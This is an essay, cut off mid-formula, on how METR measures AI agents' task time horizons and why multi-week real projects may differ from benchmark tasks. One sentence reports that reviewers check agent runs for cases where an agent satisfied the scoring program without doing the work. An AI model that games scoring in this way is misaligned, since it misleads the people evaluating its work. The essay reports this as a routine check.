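# Why long multi-week projects differ from benchmark tasks for AI agents, and what that means for forecasts

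## What does it mean to say that an AI can do a week-long task?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. Engineers call the software around the model the scaffold. It supplies the instructions, the tools and often some form of memory. With a programming scaffold such as Claude Code or Codex, an agent can read and change files, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, without anyone typing.

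One widely quoted measure of AI agents' progress is the length of the tasks they can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. By that measure, agents went from tasks of about two seconds in 2019 to tasks of about a working week in November 2026. Forecasters have used this trend to estimate when AI will take over programming. The accuracy of those estimates depends heavily on whether a week-long task in the measurement resembles a week of somebody's job or part of a multi-week project. Such projects tend to change while people work on them, and they involve colleagues and customers who want different things. Agents may be improving faster at hard, well-defined problems than at this kind of work. Judging whether they are requires knowing what the measurement consists of.

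The method comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR announced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which notes that capabilities were clearly rising fast in some sense, yet models could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR suggested that agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. If so, task length is a natural thing to measure.

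### How METR calculates a time horizon

Benchmark tasks are self-contained, fully specified pieces of work with a fixed way of scoring success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them from three suites. Sixty-six were single steps of a programmer's work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from the HCAST suite, take between one minute and thirty hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run thirty times faster.

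METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. For the 2025 paper, it collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

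Next, the agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, METR sets the pass mark at about the level people reached. Reviewers also check the runs for cases where the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work.

That leaves a scatter of points, with human time on one axis and the agent's success rate on the other, and success falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure. Written out, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

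p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* and β are the two numbers that the fitting procedure chooses for each agent. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls away on either side. METR gives the horizon for any other success rate as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80% that comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent tries each of three tasks ten times. Two people finished the middle task, one in 4 hours and the other in 16, so its length is the geometric mean of those times, 8 hours.

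| Length of task (human time) | Agent's successes in ten tries | Curve with h = 8 hours, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 2 | 20% |

The curve passes through all three points, a closer fit than real data would give. This agent has a 50% time horizon of eight hours and an 80% time horizon of two hours. The curve also predicts about a 5% chance of success on a 160-hour job (four working weeks), but the data don't test that prediction because the longest task was 32 hours.

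The slope matters, though public discussion rarely mentions it. A second agent with the same eight-hour 50% horizon but a β of 2 would have an 80% horizon of four hours, twice the first agent's, while its chance of completing the 32-hour task would be about 6% instead of 20%. The two agents would look equal if only their 50% horizons were reported. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

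Fitting a single curve to tasks that take anywhere from one second to thirty hours also has odd effects. A later analysis for METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without stray failures on easy tasks the fitted curve dropped more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

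### What the number does not measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new measurements, describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, so a 40-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 40 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error.

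An agent's 50% success rate at its time horizon largely reflects which tasks it can do, rather than an even chance on each task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on a task it always failed would not help.

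The horizon is also not the length of job that one can safely hand to an agent. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months after it came out, pointed out that work where failure has serious consequences and mistakes are hard to spot is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot measure horizons at such rates. For 99%, it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with flaws in well under 1% of them. According to the same post, an agent whose horizon has doubled may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out.

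Long tasks in METR's suite test some ability to keep a line of work going, because METR excludes tasks made long only by combining short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. The typical long task in the suite resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

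METR's tasks leave out most of the setting in which people do long work. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so that the comparison between agent and human is fair. The people it times start each task with no prior context. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project.

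An outside contractor can take much longer on a task than someone who maintains the code. Kwa and colleagues timed both groups on a small set of repairs to METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If that ratio held for longer work, which nobody has shown, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take an experienced team member between two and eight hours.

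Time horizons also depend on the field of work. METR's suite is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth, but the horizons varied widely in length. Those in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on tasks METR calls "messier", which have features of real work such as unclear goals or a changing environment.

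No task in the suite that METR used up to early 2026 involved repeated exchange with a person, whereas most jobs that last months require collaboration. According to the post for METR, a three-year horizon could therefore mean that an agent can replace somebody on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do that person's job with no feedback at all. These are very different abilities, and since no task distinguishes them, the post concludes that "there is no right answer". A one-week horizon is also ambiguous, though less so, because a person who works for a week on a real project will normally talk to someone about it.

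### From seven months to 3.6

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, added in a revised version, reached 110 minutes. The points fitted a straight line well on a logarithmic scale, with horizons doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace. The data already showed signs of faster growth from 2024.

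By the end of 2025, the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged it to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Adding a few dozen tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023 and from 109 to 89 when measured since 2024. METR attributed the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty among the added tasks, and judged the new suite better overall.

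In February METR added Opus 4.6, whose time horizon of about 12 hours depended on a small number of long tasks, none of them over 30 hours. Excluding the tasks whose text is public lowers the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a few research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. A METR staff member noted in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

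METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20, 2026, and evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks far longer than any in the original suite, and also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse than people.

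The figures now in circulation, a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, come from the news site The Information. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats them and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models at that level, but gives no success rate. The working week is probably a 50% horizon, since that has always been METR's headline number. If so, and if the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, it would be seven to ten hours, or about a day's work. The gap for Opus 4.6 was wider than that. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR found that 80% of such estimates in its earlier suite were within a factor of four of the true length, and that errors of this size tend to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

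A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, while one of 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. Comparing the two figures exaggerates how much growth accelerated between 2025 and 2026, because the seven-month figure describes the whole period since 2019 and most of the acceleration had appeared by January 2026. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between METR's January estimates for the trend since 2023 and the trend since 2024. It is better evidence that fast growth has continued than that growth has sped up again.

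*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late 2026), an outside analysis, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the final results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92.

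*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying the human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. An agent that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The trend line may be smooth partly because of luck in how difficulty happened to vary with task length. ErnestScribbler also raises a possible bias that could only be checked with METR's unpublished data. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

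## What does a multi-week project ask for that a benchmark task does not?

Compare two pieces of work, both invented, that would each take one skilled developer about six weeks, or 240 working hours.

The clinic project starts with an email from the manager of a medical practice, who asks the developer to replace the old appointment system, which everybody hates, before the supplier's contract runs out. The finance office wants every booking to carry a billing code, because missing codes delay payment. The reception staff want to book a caller in under a minute. The head of IT wants the system to use the clinic's standard login, which locks a screen after five idle minutes. In week three, a new rule takes effect that allows clinics to send text reminders only to patients whose consent is on record, but the old system has no field for consent.

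The benchmark task starts with a 60-page specification for a booking program that must draw up timetables for 200 clinics at once and answer each request within a tenth of a second. The developer gets files of doctors' hours, old records in a documented format and a few hundred sample bookings with the correct answers. She has nobody to ask for help, but she can complete the task without it. When she submits her program, a scoring program tests it on 3,000 more bookings.

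The benchmark task is probably the harder programming problem, and many developers who could build the clinic a good system would fail the benchmark task. But a time horizon measures tasks only by how long a skilled person would work on them, and these two would take the same amount of time.

### Deciding what to build

The manager doesn't explain in the email why everybody hates the old system. A competent developer spends a morning at the front desk and learns that the receptionists hate it because it double-books the nurse. She also finds out that the manager hates it because patients forget their appointments. She then makes a rough mock-up of a booking screen and lets the receptionists try it, and they remember three things they had forgotten to mention.

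Software engineers knew about this difficulty long before there were AI agents. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that deciding precisely what to build is the hardest single part of building software, and the hardest to fix later. He argued that clients do not know what they want and usually don't know which questions they need to answer. They cannot completely specify a modern program until they have tried some version of it, so he recommended early prototypes like the rough booking screen.

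Brooks also separated the essential work of devising and testing a program's concepts from the accidental work of expressing them in a programming language. Removing the accidental work entirely cannot make a project ten times faster unless that work takes more than nine-tenths of the effort. Agents now do much of the design and testing that Brooks counted as essential, but the same arithmetic applies to the work they don't do. Suppose that designing, writing and testing the code takes 140 of the clinic project's 240 hours, and that an agent does all of it instantly. The other 100 hours remain, so the project goes 2.4 times faster. The same agent would complete the entire benchmark task. To speed up the clinic project further, it would also have to find out what the clinic needs.

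Test designers leave this part out on purpose so that they can score tasks automatically and keep human times comparable. Two developers who read the manager's email differently might build two different systems, both good. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher mentions a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because they come with scoring functions and instructions on what to do. Rein adds that much of the challenge in real work is figuring out what you should be doing.

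### Requirements that change partway

The consent rule arrives when the system is half built. Before changing the code, a competent developer works out what the rule affects. Patient records need a new field, and the reminders have to check it. Receptionists have to ask callers one more question, which makes it harder to finish a booking in one minute. Until receptionists have asked them, thousands of patients will get no reminder and more of them will miss appointments, which the finance office will notice. The extra work will take four days, so the developer proposes dropping the online waiting list and gets the manager to agree.

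Brooks thought such changes unavoidable, because the users, laws and machines around software all keep changing. PPI's *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (2021), an article from an engineering training company, reports measured rates from less than 1% of requirements per calendar month to more than 4%. Suppose the clinic's system has 50 requirements and changes arrive at random. At 1% a month, the chance of at least one change is about 11% in a week and 50% over the six weeks. At 4% a month, it is 37% in a week and 94% over the six weeks. A realistic one-week task could therefore easily have no changes, while it would take some luck for a six-week project to have none. These rates may not fit small projects well, since the article's example is an application that takes three years to build.

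Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues (2008), in *Requirements Change*, report averages of 20% to 53% for the share of original requirements that change by the end of a project. At PPI's rates it would take at least five months to reach 20%, so those averages probably come from projects much longer than the clinic's. They also report that projects run late or over budget once changes exceed 0.5% to 1% a month, and a single change to the clinic's 50 requirements in six weeks exceeds that rate. But Davis and colleagues point out that earlier research had measured the cost of making changes and never the cost of refusing them. A developer who ignored the consent rule would deliver on time, but the clinic would start sending unlawful messages.

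In METR's original suite, the environment typically stays the same unless the agent changes it. A fixed task lets METR compare an agent from March with one from November. A test designer could script a rule change for week three and adjust the scoring to match, but it is much harder to script the conversation about what work to drop to make room for the change.

### What project knowledge is worth

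While examining the old records, the developer finds several hundred patients whose surnames begin with "ZZ". The prefix looks like corrupted data, and a programmer who wanted clean data would remove it during the transfer. She asks a receptionist, who explains that somebody started adding ZZ years ago to mark patients who can't climb stairs and need a ground-floor room, because the old system had no field for that.

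Kwa and colleagues call this sort of knowledge "context", meaning information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts don't have. A maintainer may guess the cause of a fault from earlier faults in the same program, and know where in the code to look and whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

The METR experiment in which outside contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers is a rare attempt to measure how much such knowledge helps. METR took five recent issues (requests for a repair or a change) from one of its own code repositories and split one in two because it described two unrelated jobs. It has times from both groups for four of the resulting six tasks.

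| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Verdict on the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step that failed with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | Usable as it was |
| Weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | Needed changes before use |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | Usable as it was |
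| Simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | Usable, with small flaws |

The contractor in the third row worked on a slightly different version of the issue. The longest of the six issues, which took a maintainer almost four hours, has no contractor time, so the comparison covers only issues that a maintainer finished in 20 minutes or less.

The ratios vary a lot, but the extra time was between 64 and 93 minutes on all four issues, even though one took the maintainer four times as long as the others. That looks more like a fixed period of getting oriented than a slowdown throughout the work. If so, multiplying the length of long tasks by 5 or 18 would greatly overstate how much time project knowledge saves. Four short jobs can't settle this, and the clinic project involves learning far more than the layout of one repository. Each new part, from billing to reminders, would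 require getting oriented again.

The contractors also lacked some knowledge that wasn't specific to METR. They had to look up a data-management tool and remind themselves how a standard statistical method works. Some of the gap is therefore ordinary technical knowledge, which the best AI models of late 2024 already had when METR ran the experiment. Those models still had trouble with the wider context. In about 30 attempts, none of them completed the comments in ten files.

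Maintainers were also better judges of finished work. Different maintainers' scores for the same solutions correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors, and maintainers took less than half as long per solution. Someone who does not know the project may therefore be unable to tell when work is wrong, including their own.

People eventually acquire this knowledge, but Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute anything of economic value. They treat a one-month horizon as a landmark partly because an agent that could work for that long might learn a project the way a new employee does.

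That requires the knowledge to be somewhere the agent can reach. Anyone at the clinic could have written down what ZZ means, though nobody did. Other knowledge is hard to write down. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and medical students who have learned a disease's symptoms from a textbook still need practice at the bedside before they can recognize it. Polanyi thought that even good instructions leave a gap, which the learner has to bridge by effort. The clinic's senior receptionist can tell from a caller's voice that a "routine" appointment should not wait until Thursday, but if the developer asked her for the rule, she would probably give a bad one. The developer would do better to watch her work for a while and let her override the software's suggestions.

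Language models learn a lot from examples without anyone stating the rules, so they could in principle learn this kind of knowledge too. But the examples exist only at the clinic's front desk. METR's tasks avoid this problem by needing little context. If they needed more, the human completion times would largely measure how fast outsiders can learn that context.

### People who want different things

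The three offices at the clinic all have reasonable requirements, but choosing a billing code takes a receptionist 40 seconds, and the standard login locks her out whenever she spends six minutes helping someone at the counter. A competent developer looks for a solution that requires only a small compromise from each office. Receptionists could pick from eight types of visit, the software could fill in a provisional code, and the finance office could correct the exceptions at the end of the day. For the login, the developer might suggest a badge reader. If the head of IT refuses, she takes the choice to the manager, explains the drawbacks of each option, and makes sure that whoever is overruled hears about it before launch day.

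In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used the name "wicked problems" for problems that nobody can state definitively before starting to solve them. Solutions to such problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and work on them tends to stop when time or money runs out. Rittel and Webber were writing about social policy. An appointment system is much tamer, partly because the manager can settle arguments, but the description of the problem still depends on who gives it. The finance office says the old system loses codes, while reception says it is slow. A scoring program would have to favor one of these descriptions or weigh them against each other, and working out how to weigh them is a large part of what the clinic is paying the developer to do.

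METR's original suite did not include other people or agents. Kwa and colleagues expected that including them would make tasks harder, since the agent would have to coordinate in real time and predict what others will do. It would also make the tasks harder to repeat. Staff at three real offices, for example, would remember the first developer's questions when the second developer arrived, and would have less patience for answering them again.

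### Late feedback and steps that nobody can undo

On the benchmark task, the developer can test her program against the sample bookings a thousand times a day. At the clinic, she can interrupt a receptionist perhaps twice a day before it becomes a nuisance, and she won't learn whether fewer patients miss their appointments until weeks after the launch. So she saves up her questions and tries the new system at one desk for a morning to learn something much sooner. METR's suite contained a few tasks that penalized requests for feedback, such as working out a hidden function with a penalty for every query. For the models of early 2025, these were among the hardest tasks of their length.

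Some steps allow only one attempt. If the system texts 9,000 patients the wrong date, no one can do more than apologize. Before the switch, the developer rehearses the transfer on a copy, keeps the old records readable for a month, and has the manager approve the final step. This caution is worth the time because a project with ten irreversible steps, each 95% likely to go well, gets through all of them only about 60% of the time. Very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, partly because timing humans on tasks that did would cost more. METR includes irreversibility and changing environments among the 16 features it uses to rate how messy a task is.

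Earlier decisions also limit later ones. Suppose that in week one the developer assumes that an appointment has exactly one patient. In week five the physiotherapist mentions group sessions, and half the program needs rewriting. Long benchmark tasks contain traps like this too, but the 60-page specification mentions group sessions somewhere, so a careful reader can plan for them. At the clinic, the developer doesn't learn about them until week five. An experienced developer tries to notice which choices will be hard to reverse, and postpones those or leaves room around them. PPI's article describes a famous case, the Y2K problem. Clients asked for dates with two-digit years, and clients and managers overruled the many engineers who warned that this would cause trouble. Software around the world then had to be repaired before the year 2000. The programs had met their specifications, and as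 Brooks pointed out, even a perfect check of a program can establish only that.

Cost is another reason tests leave so much of this out. Kwa and colleagues put a software engineer's time at about $144 an hour, so a single 240-hour attempt costs roughly $34,000, and timing three people on one such task would cost about $100,000. Rein's rough estimate for timing people on METR's whole main suite was between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he considers creating the tasks even more expensive. METR could pay for three comparable times on the benchmark task, but not on the clinic project, because the first developer to finish would already have replaced the old system.

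## Why might these abilities improve at a different rate from problem-solving?

An agent can be poor at projects like the clinic's and still be improving at them as fast as at benchmark tasks, so the claim that it improves more slowly needs a separate argument. That argument, pieced together from several writers, has four empirical premises.

| Premise | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Success on multi-week projects depends heavily on abilities that benchmark tasks hardly test, such as finding out what people want. | Scores on clean tasks predict success on real projects just as well when requirements change and people disagree. |
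| Training improves these abilities more slowly, because nobody can score them cheaply and automatically. | Training on projects with late, ambiguous results works as well, for the same computing power, as training on automatically scored tasks. |
| Skills learned on easily scored tasks carry over to such projects only in part. | Each doubling of the clean-task horizon brings a full doubling on real projects, without special training for them. |
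| Nothing else will soon make up the difference. | Agents learn a job over months as well as new employees do, or practice in simulated offices brings growth on real projects up to the clean-task rate. |

If all four premises hold, horizons on real projects will double more slowly than on clean tasks. The comparison between the clinic project and the 60-page specification makes it plausible that projects depend on abilities the tests leave out. The other premises are about rates of improvement, and there is much less evidence for them.

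### Level gaps and growth gaps

Let C be an agent's time horizon on clean tasks and R its horizon on real projects, with doubling times D_C and D_R. If the ratio between the two horizons is G today, then after *t* months it is

C/R = G × 2^(t/D_C − t/D_R)

If the doubling times are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays at G (a level gap). If D_R is longer than D_C, the ratio keeps increasing (a growth gap).

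Suppose the best agents have a horizon of 40 hours on clean tasks and 8 hours on real projects, and the clean-task horizon doubles every 3.6 months. After a year, it is about 400 hours. If there is only a level gap, the project horizon also grows tenfold, to 80 hours. If there is also a growth gap, and the project horizon doubles only every 7.2 months, it reaches about 25 hours, and the clean-task horizon goes from 5 times as long as the project horizon to 16 times as long. A level gap delays every milestone by the same number of months, while a growth gap delays later milestones more than earlier ones.

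Today's measurement would be 40 hours and 8 hours in either case, so a single comparison of agents' performance on clean and messy work, however careful, cannot show which kind of gap it is. Finding out requires repeating the comparison on agents released at different times.

AI agents seem able to perform much worse on one measure than another yet improve at a similar rate on both. METR's 80% horizons and its horizons for operating a computer by sight are both far below its headline figures, but have grown at a broadly similar pace to them. The computer-use figures come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which treats the result for any single benchmark as noisy.

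In the April 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that agents' horizons are two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, which are closer to ordinary work, than on METR's suite. He thinks this ratio isn't growing rapidly. On easily verified programming tasks, whose results a program can check cheaply and quickly, he estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. Together, these estimates imply that horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on easily verified programming tasks than on ordinary company work.

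The factor of 20, though large, does not show a difference in growth rates. Greenblatt had earlier expected it to be about 4, but the change reflects a corrected forecast, not a measured trend. His only observation about the trend between METR's tasks and company work counts against a difference in growth rates, though it is an impression and not a measurement.

### What developers can score

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of an agent's skill then comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and software makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. On the booking benchmark, a program can score an attempt in minutes. At the clinic, somebody would have to judge whether the new system suits the place, and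 the three offices might give three different scores.

Projects also yield few examples. In six weeks, one computer could run a one-hour task about a thousand times, and a thousand computers could run it a million times. The clinic project yields one result in that time, because extra computing power doesn't make receptionists answer questions sooner. Dwarkesh Patel made the same point about much shorter work in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. If an office task takes an agent two hours, two hours pass before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly.

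The result of a long project is hard to learn from even when it arrives. If fewer patients miss appointments after a project to send them reminders, the reminders may have worked, or the flu season may have ended. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of a thousand, the other 999 score zero, even though some came close.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that researchers keep running into this problem. A single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly score individual steps. A trainer could reward an agent for asking about the ZZ prefix before deleting it, without waiting for the clinic to open, but someone has to know in advance that asking is the right step. Chen and colleagues also warn that training scores and test scores may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If they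 do, an agent could improve on both without getting better at the job.

The difficulty of scoring projects doesn't by itself imply that these abilities improve more slowly, because training on projects might always have been less efficient by about the same factor. However, Greenblatt thinks that "taste" and "judgment", meaning sensible decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, are improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skills. One explanation in his post is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, except in fields where developers also use a lot of reinforcement learning, and that pretraining is improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

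If horizons on projects that depend on judgment grew only as fast as pretraining improved, they would double every 7 to 11 months instead of every 3.6. This estimate depends on a guess about pretraining and on one researcher's experience of automating small research projects. Greenblatt also expected pretraining to advance unusually fast in 2026, in which case the slowdown might not occur.

### Checking while the agent works

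Work that is easy to check also helps an agent after training. An agent working on the booking benchmark can spend days writing extra tests, running them and fixing whatever fails. If it misunderstands something, a failing test may expose the mistake the next day, whereas at the clinic a misunderstanding of what the receptionists need can go unnoticed until launch.

Greenblatt thinks this second benefit may be the larger one. He sees a big drop in performance between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only their trainers can check. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check looks much smaller to him. If he is right, the difficulty of scoring projects during training explains less of agents' weakness than the premises suggest, and part of that weakness could be remedied without training. For example, an agent might do much better at the clinic if a receptionist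 were always available to answer its questions.

Tasks that are easy to verify are often also easy to divide. A large team of strangers could copy an existing program by each fixing one failing test, without anyone understanding the whole program. Part of agents' lead on such tasks may come from this divisibility rather than from more training on them. If so, more training of the same kind might do little for a project that one person has to understand from beginning to end.

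### Learning on the job

A model normally stops changing once its training ends. Anything an agent then learns about the clinic has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, or into notes it can read later. Such a model lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep updating itself from new experience after training.

In a 2025 essay, Patel calls this the main reason companies get so little ordinary labor out of AI. He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions improved during the session as it picked up his preferences, but it had lost them by the next session. Claude Code summarized its sessions, but it would still undo a hard-won improvement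 because the summary left out the reason for it.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that AI companies would not pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel if models were about to learn such things on the job. Many skills are also too specific to one workplace to teach in advance. A biologist told Patel that her work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy, but Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that it isn't worth building a training program for every such judgment. He expected human-level continual learning to take perhaps another five to ten years.

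Whether forgetting produces a level gap or a growth gap depends on how the disadvantage changes with project length. If an agent loses a fixed amount of time once per project, as METR's outside contractors seemed to on each issue, that time is a smaller share of a longer project. If it has to get oriented again in every session, it loses the same share of its time at any length, which makes a level gap. The disadvantage increases with length only if long projects require understanding that builds up over months and can't be recorded in notes. Patel assumes in his saxophone example that many jobs are like this. Polanyi's examples of knowledge that people can't put into words suggest that some are.

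Greenblatt replied to the 2025 essay that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. Agents are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn the same thing, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research. He gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's date of 2032.

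Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, doubted that agents need continual learning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he said that a model can take in as much text at once as a person reads in days or weeks, and that unfamiliarity with the code is not among the main complaints he hears about Claude Code. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written memory of the project. Amodei also guessed that Anthropic or another company would solve continual learning within a year or two.

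Greenblatt later estimated, in the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast debate *Ryan Greenblatt*, that the best models could in an hour understand a large codebase about as well as a person who had worked on it for a few weeks, though not as well as someone with two years' experience. For Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, from 2024 and early 2025, he put the equivalent human working time at about a day. If "a few weeks" means three, that time doubled every four to six months, which is close to the pace on clean tasks. These are offhand guesses about code, where the written record is unusually good.

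Three benchmarks from 2026 tried to measure continual learning directly. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared each system that kept its experience with a copy that started every problem fresh. They calculated the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

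The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, achieved a gain of 25%. The same model with a notepad gained 18%, and other dedicated memory systems also did poorly. In one of the six tests, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that is reorganized halfway through. Systems often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

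*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested five agents on series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents that remembered the earlier problems led fresh copies by 24 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Experience made the agents faster but did not reliably improve their final results. With so little time per problem, the study cannot show what months of experience would do.

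*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) comes closest to office work. It has 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These figures are little evidence of whether the agent was learning, because an agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would get almost the same totals (about 45% and 24%).

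None of these studies was designed to track several generations of models, so they mostly describe the current level. The results of Qin and colleagues allow a crude comparison. On their measure of how much sooner an agent finds good solutions, the benefit from experience rose from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.1 for the newer GPT-5.6-Sol, but fell from 20.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 7.5 for the newer and larger Opus 5. Stronger models may have less to gain because they find good solutions quickly even without experience.

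### The case against a growing gap

People who expect no growth gap, or only a brief one, dispute the premise that skills carry over only in part. The formulas above make the disagreement more precise. Suppose each doubling of the clean-task horizon brings *k* doublings of the project horizon. Then

D_R = D_C / k

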